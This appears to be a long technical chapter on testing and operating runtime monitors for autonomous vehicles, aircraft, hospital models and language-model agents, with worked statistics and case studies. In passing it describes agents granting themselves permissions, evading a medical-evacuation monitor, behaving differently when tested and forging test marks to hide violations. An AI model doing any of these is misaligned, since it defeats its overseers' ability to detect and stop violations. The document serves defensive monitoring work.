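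The monitor combines three checks. The spatial check covers where aircraft and records may go. In one example, a landing zone must be more than 4 km from a threat, measured only along routes that terrain does not block. The rule forbids a zone 3 km away in the open but allows one 2.5 km away behind a hill. The same calculation works for data, with computer systems in place of landing zones and open channels in place of routes. A record with personal details must not have an open path to a system outside the permitted medical network.

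The temporal check covers order and deadlines. An aircraft may launch only with a recent clearance and launch authority, and it must launch within an hour of the report if the casualty is urgent. Permission to share one casualty's record does not cover another's. The text check searches free text for a fixed list of words that suggest personal details or military cargo.

Some violations can be detected only by combining past events, text and physical position. Suppose the agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line and then amends the cargo manifest. The cargo field still reads "cargo", and only the accompanying text mentions ammunition. Each step is acceptable alone, but the aircraft may not cross the line with ammunition under a medical marking. To refuse the crossing, the monitor needs the history of the marking, the text of the manifest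 and the position of the aircraft.

### Review against hazards

Engineers use "validation" in a narrow sense to mean checking whether a monitor enforces the properties people intended, and "verification" to mean checking whether its code implements the written specification. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for monitors on NASA's experimental vehicles. No tool can do this validation by itself, because what people intended exists only in their heads and in documents written in ordinary language.

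One method derives the rules from the hazards. Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher (2022), in *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification*, begin with a tree whose root is an undesired event, such as radiation damage to a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. The branches are the faults and attacks that could lead to this event. Gates between the levels specify whether one cause is enough, or whether all of them, a certain number of them, or a particular sequence of them must occur.

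The engineers then remove the branches that need no monitoring and assign an observable event to every remaining node below the root. They identify these events from the system's logs or by asking the people who built it. This step can expose a gap before anyone writes a rule, because a node without an observable event marks a hazard that the monitor cannot detect. Finally, the engineers translate the gates into monitoring rules and generate the monitor.

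Fixed translations for the gates also prevent some mistakes. If a hazard needs any two of three events, there are six possible sequences: *ab*, *ac*, *ba*, *bc*, *ca* and *cb*. For any three of six events there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120, and an engineer who lists them by hand could easily omit one. However, the trees contain no deadlines, so the time limits have to come from elsewhere, and any hazard missing from the tree will also be missing from the monitor.

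Reviewers can also group a specification's rules by level and look for levels that have none. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* (Schirmer, Torens and colleagues) sorts the rules for an autonomous aircraft into five levels: single components, systems, the whole aircraft, the mission and the operation. A rule for a single component might require a value from the lidar every second. A rule for the operation might require an emergency landing site within one kilometre at all times. If each rule covers only one sensor, the reviewers should ask how the monitor would detect that the aircraft can no longer complete its mission.

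In the evacuation case, the rules came from written obligations, such as the limits on sharing medical records. But Kekatos and colleagues treated the safe distances and time windows as adjustable settings and did not check them against military doctrine.

### Handwritten and generated code

A programmer can introduce errors when turning a correct rule into code. Schirmer and colleagues compare two monitors that check whether, after a command to climb, the altitude rises over three successive readings within one second. The RTLola version takes six lines, including comments, while the handwritten version takes about 40 lines of pseudocode and uses a separate timer.

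The handwritten version contains an error that Schirmer and colleagues do not discuss. It stores whether the last three readings were rising and overwrites the result at every new reading. When the one-second timer expires, the monitor checks only the latest result. If the aircraft climbs for half a second and then levels off, it has met the requirement, but the handwritten monitor reports a violation. The RTLola version closes its timer as soon as it detects the climb, so it reports no violation.

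Generated code avoids such slips only if the generator is correct. Copilot, a NASA monitoring language unrelated to Microsoft's assistant, translates rules into C. Scott and colleagues list three ways to verify generated code. Engineers can prove the compiler correct once, which has taken teams several years for general-purpose languages. The compiler can annotate its output so that a separate program can check a proof that the code is correct. Or a tool can compare each specification with its compiled code, an approach called translation validation.

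Three approaches to verification have been tried on monitors. VeriMon, the verified successor to the monitoring program MonPoly, has a proof of the monitoring engine itself, so users do not need a new proof for each rule. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020) describes a compiler that produces Rust code with annotations for a proof checker. Scott and colleagues chose translation validation and built their tool, CopilotVerifier, in just under a year.

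### How the proof works

In one of Scott and colleagues' examples, the monitor is a thermostat that averages five temperatures, turns the heating on if the average is below 18 °C and turns it off if the average is above 21 °C. The specification describes an endless stream of temperatures, but the C program stores only five at a time, in a buffer where each new reading replaces the oldest.

CopilotVerifier proves that the two behave identically by a method called bisimulation. It first shows that they start in matching states, with 19.5 °C in all five places. It then assumes that the states match before some step and shows, for every possible new reading, that

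- both call the same response functions with the same values, and
- their states match again after the step.

By induction, the two versions match at every step of every run. A solver checks the inductive step for all possible readings at once by treating the reading as an unknown. CopilotVerifier also shows either that neither version can crash or that both crash on exactly the same inputs.

The tool found several errors in Copilot, including unsafe memory use and incorrect C code. In one case, the C version of a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero, while the specification gave 0. The developers have fixed all the errors.

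Scott and colleagues also used the tool for drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. One monitor there warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal, before they happened. The proof was only part of the evidence used to justify flying the monitor. Randomised tests and measurements supported the claims that the monitor used limited time and memory and would not crash.

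The proof by Scott and colleagues depends on the C compiler, their model of the compiler's intermediate code and their encoding of the Copilot language all being correct. For decimal arithmetic, the tool checks only that both versions apply the same operations in the same order, so it would miss a harmful rounding error that both share. It also verifies code compiled without optimisation, so users who optimise the final version have to trust that the compiler preserves the program's behaviour.

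The thermostat also shows why proving that the C code matches the specification cannot replace reviewing the specification. A comment in the specification says the average covers the last five temperatures, but the specification and the C code both average the five readings before the current one. A sudden drop in temperature therefore affects the heating one step late. CopilotVerifier correctly accepts the program because both versions have the same delay. The delay hardly matters for heating, but with ten readings a second, a car moving at 10 m/s would travel another metre before its monitor reacted.

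### Comparison with an independent engine

When no proof is available, engineers can use differential testing, which means running two separately written monitors on the same traces and investigating every disagreement. Ferrando used it to check AgenticRV against a second evaluator. Kekatos and colleagues compared their temporal check with MonPoly, a monitor developed by other researchers. On 18 recorded runs with 32 time points, both monitors found violations at the same six points and no others.

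The researchers also tried DejaVu, an engine whose basic language has no time limits, and gave it the rules without their deadlines. It found five of the six violations. It missed the sixth, an evacuation that started too late, because detecting it requires a deadline. The test also showed that the researchers' export placed events in time incorrectly. A single tool call can make several facts true at once, for example by opening a channel and moving a record. If the export lists them as successive steps, every time window becomes wrong without any error message.

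Agreement between two engines is weaker evidence than a proof. Two of the six parts of the temporal rules, those for a missing clearance and a missing launch authority, never fired because no test run lacked either. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that they would fire when needed. The same team wrote both versions of the rules, so both could contain the same misreading of the policy. MonPoly checked only the temporal rules, and only on saved traces rather than while the agent was running.

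### Coverage tests

Even a correct monitor misses actions that never pass through it. When Kekatos and colleagues audited their system, they found actions that no rule covered and permissions the agent could grant itself. They found both problems only after finishing the rest of the evaluation, and neither the rules nor the comparison with MonPoly had revealed them.

To address the first problem, a coverage test now starts from the tools instead of the rules. For each of the five tools that can place a record, the test tries to put one in a forbidden place and passes only if the attempt is refused. All five tools now pass. To address the second problem, the monitor now records who issued each permission and ignores any issued by the agent.

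A coverage test checks only the tools on its list, so a developer who adds a tool without listing it leaves a gap. Generating the list automatically from the software that runs the tools is safer. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 applies the idea of coverage more broadly. According to Schirmer and colleagues, it calls for coverage by the monitor, the recovery functions and the runtime assurance system as a whole.

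### Injected faults

Engineers usually have to cause faults to measure whether a monitor catches them. In fault injection, they introduce a known fault at a known time and record whether a rule fires and how soon. Tsai and Hariri injected faulty driving commands, and the weld and runway tests used artificially blurred images. Tests also need fault-free runs to measure how much the monitor reduces the system's availability when nothing is wrong.

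Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine runs that end in a violation, which they call attacks, and nine legitimate runs. They then switched the three checks on and off.

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Spatial only | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Temporal only | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Text only | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Temporal and text | 4 of 9 (44%) |
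| Spatial and text | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| All three, default policy | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| All three, strict policy | 0 of 9 (0%) |

None of these combinations blocked a legitimate run. A match on the word list is only a hint of a violation, so the monitor returns "presumably violated". The strict policy then blocks the call, while the default policy passes it to a human operator. One attack could be detected only through the word list, and Kekatos and colleagues count it as successful under the default policy, although a careful operator might have stopped it.

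The single checks did badly partly because the spatial and temporal checks depend on the text check to identify which records contain personal details. With this information supplied, the spatial check caught four of the nine attacks and the temporal check caught three, but together they still missed three.

A monitor that checked each call without any history let six of the nine attacks through and blocked three of the nine legitimate runs. Kekatos and colleagues built this monitor themselves in the style of AgentSpec, so the result is better evidence about the value of history than about AgentSpec.

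Here too, the same people designed the rules and the attacks, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. A second set of tests, for an agent that plans supply convoys, gave the same percentages in every row, but each convoy attack was a deliberate copy of an evacuation attack with the details changed. The matching results show that the monitor can be moved to another task with about forty lines of new material, but they don't independently confirm the perfect score.

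### Generated scenarios

Kekatos and colleagues next used a program to vary the tests. It changed distances, terrain, the timing of permissions, the content of records and the position of the decisive step, and it added harmless calls in between. Each legitimate variant differed from an attack only in the factor that made the attack a violation.

The program soon exposed an error that the handwritten tests could not have found. The monitor looked up permissions under the name of the partner organisation's network when the agent opened a channel to the partner, but under the partner's own name when the agent sent a record directly. It therefore missed valid permissions filed under the other name, and refused all 33 legitimate cases of this kind. In the handwritten attack, the agent had no permission at all, so the refusal looked correct even though the lookup had failed for the wrong reason.

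After the researchers corrected the lookup, the monitor made no mistakes on 400 generated scenarios for each of the two agents. The best pair of checks still missed 28% of the attacks.

### How many trials are enough

A run of successes puts a limit on how often a monitor is likely to fail. If it misses each fault independently with probability *p*, the chance that it misses none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

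*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For nine trials this gives 28%. Kekatos and colleagues use a slightly different formula, the Wilson interval, and get 29.9%. So a monitor that misses more than a quarter of all attacks could still have caught all nine.

| Independent faults, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When the number of faults *n* is large, the upper bound on the miss rate is close to 3/*n*, so engineers need about 3,000 faults without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. If the monitor misses one, they need about 4,700 faults in total.

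The main practical argument for injecting faults is that waiting for that many natural ones is rarely possible. A system that fails once in 100 hours would have to run for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, to produce 3,000 failures. A fleet of 100 such systems would need about four months, but it would rely on an unproven monitor throughout.

The calculation also requires the test faults to be independent samples of the faults that occur in use. Replaying one recording 3,000 times gives no more information than playing it once. The generated scenarios lower the Wilson bound to 1.8% for missed attacks and 2.0% for wrong refusals, but all are variations on seven families that Kekatos and colleagues devised. The bounds therefore apply to new scenarios from those families, not to the miss rate on other kinds of attack.

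An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which would make the recorded traces less representative of real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has concluded from its own tests that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Searching for the monitor's own errors

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) searches for simulated drives in which the monitor is wrong. Testing on random scenarios is inefficient because the monitor already handles most of them. Searching for crashes is not ideal either, since a crash that the monitor predicted correctly reveals little about what it misses.

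One monitor predicts whether a car controlled by Apollo will crash within the next three seconds. It uses the last ten frames of data from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software. Each drive gets an error score, which is the average absolute difference between the predicted risk and the correct answer. The predicted risk ranges from 0 to 1, and the correct answer is 1 if a crash follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the predicted risks in four frames are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the correct answers are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The errors are 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, so the score is 0.43.

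To create a new drive, the program picks an earlier one at random. It then either changes the speeds, positions and timings of the other vehicles slightly or draws completely new values. The probability of a slight change is 0.15 + 0.7*V*, where

*V* = ½(*μ* + 2*σ*)(1 − *D*).

Here *μ* is the average error score of similar drives, *σ* is their standard deviation, and *D* rises from 0 towards 1 as the program tries more drives of that kind. With *μ* = 0.3, *σ* = 0.2 and *D* = 0.5, *V* is 0.175 and the probability is 27%. So the search stays longer where the monitor makes large or inconsistent errors but moves on once it has explored an area. After every ten drives, the program retrains the monitor on everything collected so far.

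Cheng and colleagues compared this search with two others, giving each five rounds of ten drives. The table shows the share of dangerous frames, those less than three seconds before a crash, that the monitor flagged. They set the thresholds so that 5% of safe frames raised false alarms. The difficult crashes are those the first monitor missed at a stricter threshold.

| Source of the new training drives | Highway, all crashes | Highway, difficult crashes | Junction, all crashes | Junction, difficult crashes |
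|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first monitor) | 47% | 25% | 76% | 35% |
| Random drives | 51% | 29% | 75% | 41% |
| Search for crashes | 47% | 31% | 77% | 44% |
| Search for the monitor's errors | 54% | 40% | 78% | 47% |

The gains over all crashes are uncertain, because the first monitor's result on the highway varied by about eight percentage points between training runs. The gains on difficult crashes are larger, but comparing with the first monitor exaggerates them, because Cheng and colleagues chose crashes that monitor had missed. Almost any retrained version would look better on them. Random drives are a fairer comparison, and the search for errors still does better than they do by 11 points on the highway and 6 at the junction.

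Even the best version missed about half of the dangerous highway frames, and fewer than a quarter of the highway frames it flagged were dangerous. All the drives took place in a simulator, which cannot fully reproduce real sensors and traffic.

A search can also show that a monitor lacks the information it needs. Torfah and colleagues trained their first monitor for the taxiing aircraft on 500 simulations, using the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It learned to raise alarms mainly on clear afternoons, because of the shadow problem described earlier. In simulations with this monitor on, the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long skid marks covered the centre line. More training on the same inputs could not have solved this, because none of them described the runway's surface. After the researchers added skid marks to the inputs,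 the monitor handed over control on long stretches of skid marks and returned it afterwards.

### Closed-loop trials

In a closed-loop trial, the monitor's decision affects what happens next, so the trial tests the response as well as the detection. Recorded traces cannot test the response, including whether a warning leaves enough time to react. The monitor of Cheng and colleagues looks three seconds ahead, but a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² takes four seconds to stop. A correct warning could therefore come too late to prevent a crash, and the study did not test whether the car could have braked or swerved in time.

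Kekatos and colleagues tested the monitor's response, using a simple planning program in place of the language model. The planner tries to deliver a casualty's record as fast as possible and does not know the rules on sharing. If the monitor refuses a destination, the planner tries the next one. If a permission is missing, it requests the permission and tries again. They compared two experimental conditions that differed only in whether the monitor could block calls.

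| Result in 400 simulated missions | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| Records delivered | 100% | 85% |

The monitor blocked at least one call in 308 missions. The planner found a permitted way to deliver the record in 248 of these and stopped trying in the other 60. Recovery typically took two extra tool calls and one more round of planning. No violations occurred in 400 missions, which puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 1%.

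Kekatos and colleagues attribute the lost deliveries to the lack of a permitted destination, in which case the monitor is right to let the mission fail. Their numbers do not fully match this explanation, because they count 79 missions without a permitted route, but only 60 failed, and none of the other 19 broke a rule. Those 19 probably involved records without personal details, which the agent could send anywhere.

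The recovery rate also depends on how well the planner reacts to a refusal. This planner had fixed instructions for each kind of refusal, and a language model may react less sensibly. In a smaller trial with Llama 3.2, the small model that Ferrando also used, malicious instructions led to a violation in 6 of 12 missions without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. Without malicious instructions, there was one violation in 12 missions without the monitor and none with it, too few to show an effect.

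In the smaller trial, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission when there were no malicious instructions, and 2.4 when there were. Most of these refusals therefore slowed down missions that would have broken no rule anyway. The monitor had refused no calls in the nine legitimate recorded runs, but Kekatos and colleagues had written those runs to comply with the rules. A language model that does not know the rules makes many forbidden requests, even if it would have ended in a permitted state.

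### Heartbeats and updates

A monitor that passed every test before release can still stop working later. If it sends a regular heartbeat, such as the "no violation" message suggested earlier for robot monitors, another component can raise an alarm or start the fallback when the messages stop. Schirmer and colleagues' rule that the lidar must produce a value every second applies the same check to a sensor.

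Engineers can test a heartbeat by stopping the monitor and measuring how long the system takes to respond. Suppose the monitor sends a heartbeat every second and the alarm sounds after two seconds without one. If the monitor crashes, the system detects it one to two seconds later, and a car at 10 m/s travels up to 20 m before then. With a heartbeat every 0.1 s and a limit of 0.2 s, the car travels at most 2 m, but a brief network delay is more likely to cause a false alarm.

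A heartbeat proves only that the part of the program that sends it is running. If one process sends the heartbeats and another evaluates the rules, the heartbeats can continue after the second has stopped. A stronger test is to send the monitor a marked event that should make a rule fire and check that the alarm arrives. The system must recognise the mark and not carry out the real response. The monitored AI must not be able to copy the mark, or it could label a real violation as a test.

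Updates can also invalidate earlier test results while the monitor keeps running normally. Repeating every test after every change would take a lot of resources, but most changes affect only some of the six questions.

| Change | Tests to repeat first |
|---|---|
| New rule or limit | Hazard review, check of the code, fault tests |
| New compiler or compiler settings | Check of the code |
| New tool or permission for an agent | Coverage test, fault tests |
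| New AI model | Fault tests, closed-loop trials |
| New sensor or surroundings | Hazard review, fault tests, false-alarm rate |
| Retrained monitor | Fault tests, false-alarm rate, closed-loop trials |

For many users, the most common of these changes is a new AI model. Kekatos and colleagues point out that military staffs buy their models and receive updates on the supplier's schedule. A monitor that checks only tool calls can keep its rules when the model changes. But the new model may make different mistakes or respond differently when a call is refused, so the detection and recovery rates measured with the old model may no longer apply.

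Automation makes repeated checks practical. Scott and colleagues' proof covered a monitor that warns a drone when another aircraft comes too close. The main step took less than a second, so engineers could rerun it after every edit. Generated scenarios are also easy to rerun, and engineers can permanently keep any case that exposed an error in the collection. Kekatos and colleagues reran all their experiments after correcting the gaps the audit had found.

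Retraining needs more care because the drives that exposed a monitor's errors become its training data. A retrained monitor will usually do well on those drives even if it has not improved on others, so Cheng and colleagues measured each version on separate drives. If engineers repeatedly retrain and keep the version that does best on the same test drives, those drives gradually become a less reliable test, and the engineers need to collect new ones.

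## Monitors in routine use

Once a monitor is in service, its value also depends on whether it receives the data it needs, whether anyone responds to its alarms and whether users leave it switched on. Public evidence on these points is scarce and comes mostly from surveys, manufacturers and a few well-documented systems.

### What developers reported using

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, conducted between April and June 2019, of people who build spacecraft, aircraft, vehicles and other systems with autonomous functions. Of the 110 qualifying respondents, 34 answered the questions on runtime monitoring. Only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, so the results mainly describe monitors for conventional software.

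The most common method was checking that variables stayed within set ranges (29%), followed by monitoring requirements (21%) and checking that a commanded action had its intended effect (16%). *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* also lists architectures such as ASTM F3269, the aviation standard described earlier, as an option, but fewer respondents chose it. A second question covered what happened after a violation.

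| Response to a violation | Share |
|---|---|
| Notify a human operator | 30% |
| Hand control to the operator | 20% |
| Automatic action, such as landing immediately | 16% |
| Adapt the mission | 14% |
| Treat it like a system failure | 14% |
| Take control away from the operator | 3% |

The paper calls these figures percentages of respondents, but 30% is impossible with 34 respondents, since ten would be 29% and eleven would be 32%. The figures are almost certainly shares of all the options selected, because they add up to 97% before the "other" answers even though respondents could choose several options. The smallest number of selections that reproduces every figure in the table is 64, including 19 for notifying an operator. If the figures are shares of selections, at least 19 of the 34 respondents (56%) used notification.

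With the correction, notification looks more common, and half of all the ticks go to responses that rely on an operator. Such responses work better for a spacecraft that can wait for instructions than for a car in traffic. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues asked which methods people used but did not ask how many failures those methods caught.

### What practitioners find difficult

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published more recent evidence in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on three workshops, held in April and May 2025, and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended the workshops. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by topic, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The report covers monitoring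 broadly, including user surveys and incident reports, and concentrates on generative AI.

Drift was one of the main difficulties. Participants asked how to detect that a model had become stale and whether anyone had established a performance baseline. A drift test like the one described earlier needs such a baseline because it measures departures from a nominal mean. To find out whether drift has made the model less accurate, engineers also need correct answers for recent cases, which are often late, expensive or unavailable.

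Scattered logs were another problem. An agent's model, tools and databases may run on different servers, each with its own log, and communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. This matters most for rules about order, because a monitor cannot check that an approval came before a repair if the two events are in separate logs whose clocks are out of sync.

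Participants also wanted trusted guidelines and tools, and some did not know which quantities to monitor. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". In this report's terms, that organisation had events and perhaps conditions but no defined action.

Privacy can make monitoring harder because activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. An engineer may want to strip out names and account numbers, but in Ferrando's test with several incidents, removing the identifiers let an approval for one incident count for another. Replacing each name with a consistent code would preserve the link between events, though timestamps and other details might still identify a person.

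Rao and colleagues do not estimate how common these problems are. They counted comments and papers, not organisations, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring may be more aware of its problems than most. The findings are still useful as a list of ways a working detector can fail to produce a useful alarm.

### A rule that acts at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has one of the better publicly available service records of any monitor. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness in a hard turn. It contains no AI and supervises a human pilot, but it follows the same pattern of trigger, condition and action. It is also one of the few monitors that take control away from the operator.

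The system repeatedly predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery. Skoog's NASA presentation, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes this path as a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull-up and a climb. The software compares the path with a stored terrain map, using the highest point at each distance ahead. When the predicted path only just clears the terrain, the system carries out the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

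The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three principles in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off. If it often interrupted low-level flying, some would do so and lose its protection.

Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own comfort threshold to establish when an intervention becomes acceptable. They also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The rule has to fire within the nuisance budget, which is the time between the moment pilots would stop seeing a recovery as a nuisance and the last moment a full-performance recovery would clear the ground.

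The designers measured the margin in seconds because a fixed height would not work for every dive. Suppose an aircraft flies at *v* = 250 m/s in a dive at angle *γ*, and its recovery bends the flight path with a constant acceleration *a* of 4 g, or 39.2 m/s². If the recovery must begin *t* seconds before the last possible moment, it has to start at a height of about

*h* = *vt* sin *γ* + (*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos *γ*).

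The first term is the height lost during the spare time, and the second is the height lost during the pull-up. The table uses *t* = 1.5 s, the shortest margin that Skoog's test plan allowed, and leaves out the time needed to roll.

| Dive angle | Lost in 1.5 s | Lost in the pull-up | Height at which the rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 188 m | 214 m | 401 m |
| 60° | 325 m | 797 m | 1,122 m |

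A fixed threshold of 401 m would be far too late in the steeper dive, and one of 1,122 m would interrupt many harmless shallow dives. This is also why a "last-moment" rule can fire at an altitude that sounds safe. Popular Science describes two cases over a Nevada test range in which the pilots had lost consciousness. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet (790 m) in one and 4,000 feet (1,220 m) in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

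### Saves and nuisance activations

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* lists the 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including an F-22 whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The counts probably differ because they date from different times and include different aircraft.

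Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would have crashed without the monitor. That judgment is fairly reliable when an unconscious pilot is diving at the ground, but less so when a conscious pilot might have pulled up a second later. Even if a few saves are doubtful, the record is strong evidence that a late, automatic intervention can work outside a test range.

The laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as the share of past accidents that engineers designed the system to prevent. Calculating its detection rate in service requires both the number of saves and the number of ground collisions in which the system was fitted and failed to act. With 12 saves, the observed rate would be 100% if there were no such collisions and 80% if there were three.

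Figures on nuisance activations come from testing. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reported more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours, in a programme that included low-level flights to look for unwarranted pull-ups. A member of the design team said that the final flight had no unwarranted pull-ups, even when the aircraft was low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. However, test pilots know the system unusually well, and there is no count of nuisance activations in ordinary service to set against the number of saves. A record of how often pilots switched the system off, and why, would help fill that gap.

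Pilots can also trust the system too much. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as an intervention approaches. Test pilots found that the arrows made the system easier to predict, but Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground than before. The monitor can then prevent individual crashes while pilots take more risks.

### Drift in hospital models

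The main problem for a hospital model is often a change in the patients. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a model at the University of Michigan Hospital that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising false alerts.

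*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of the first COVID-19 cases, although the number of inpatients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

A simple monitor could have detected this by tracking the daily share of patients with an alert, without waiting for diagnoses. It could not have shown whether the additional alerts were wrong, because many COVID-19 patients were seriously ill and some did have sepsis. A doctor would have had to review a sample of the alerts before deciding whether to change the threshold or switch the model off. The increase mattered whatever its cause, because nurses had to deal with more than twice as many alerts per patient during a crisis.

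Kore and colleagues (2024) tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using both the natural change caused by COVID-19 and changes they introduced. They concluded that measuring a model's performance is a poor substitute for monitoring its inputs, because the inputs can change considerably while performance barely changes. How well the detectors worked depended heavily on the number of images and the characteristics of the patients.

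The dependence on sample size puts small hospitals at a disadvantage. If a detector needs 500 images to detect a certain change, a hospital that takes 100 a day will have enough in five days, but one that takes 10 a day will need 50 days. A small hospital could pool its data with others, but a change that affected only its own patients would then be harder to detect.

The experiments also support responding to a drift alarm by checking the model on new labels, since switching off a model that still performs well would do more harm than good. Michigan suspended its model for a more direct reason, the burden of spurious alerts.

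### Commercial monitoring of agents

Companies now sell monitoring for language-model agents as a cloud service. In September 2026, Google offered selected customers a service called Agent Anomaly Detection (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). It checks for unsafe combinations of tools, misuse of permissions, endless loops, excessive spending and agents that depart from their assigned role.

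Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of detection. Small statistical models first scan the logs for unusual sessions. A language model then examines the flagged sessions and decides whether they are a threat. The third layer looks at individual tool calls and their parameters. Each finding comes with a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions.

Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that looks up a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Every call is permitted and none produces an error, so a rule that checks one call at a time would not fire. A rule could count the calls, but only if someone had thought to write it beforehand. But the user may simply have wanted the catalogue, and only the business can say whether that is acceptable.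 Google is developing a way for customers to define their own anomalies, in ordinary language or as fixed rules, and to test them on past traffic.

The service analyses logs asynchronously, so it adds no delay to the agent but can only flag a problem. To stop an agent from emailing a customer list to the wrong address, a company still needs a gate in front of the email tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes a separate Google service that monitors for more conventional signs of an attack, such as connections to known malicious addresses.

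The service covers only agents that run on Google's platform, use its Python development kit and record the full text of prompts and responses. Other agents do not appear even in its list of agents that a customer could monitor. The customer must then switch on the analysis for each listed agent. A security team that looks only at this list could easily overestimate how much of the company's agent activity the service covers. Comparing the list with an independent inventory, such as the accounts that have permission to use company tools, would reveal the missing agents.

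The first layer also limits how many harmful sessions the service can detect, because the language model examines only the sessions that layer flags. If the first layer flags 80% of harmful sessions and the language model recognises 90% of those, the service detects 72%. A perfect language model would raise this only to 80%. These percentages are invented, since Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

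AI developers also monitor how people use their models. Anthropic, for example, uses a tool called Clio to look for patterns in conversations with its Claude models. Rao and colleagues note that these patterns may not apply to another company's model, and that Clio cannot definitively establish what a user intended. A developer whose monitor flags a request for information about a poison, for instance, may be unable to tell whether the user is writing a novel or planning to poison someone. Companies' monitoring figures would be comparable only if each company stated what share of activity it monitored, how many alerts the monitor raised, and how many of them a reviewer confirmed.

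### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk systems, which include many that companies use for recruitment or credit scoring and some in medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically log events throughout its lifetime |
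| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to its instructions, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan |

Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must also suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This supplies the action that one of the NIST participants found missing. The Act does not set a numerical threshold for such a risk, so the deployer must still choose the condition. None of the three articles requires a monitor that can block an operation before it takes effect.

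The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

Six months of logs may be too little to detect slow drift. If the patients or customers a model serves change gradually over two years, a deployer that deletes everything older than six months will compare each month's data with data that has already drifted. Keeping monthly averages for longer would preserve the baseline without retaining personal data.

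### Failures that raised no alarm

Operating records consist mostly of alarms and their outcomes, so they can show what share of alarms were correct but not what share of failures the monitor caught. An organisation learns about the failures the monitor missed only if something else reveals them.

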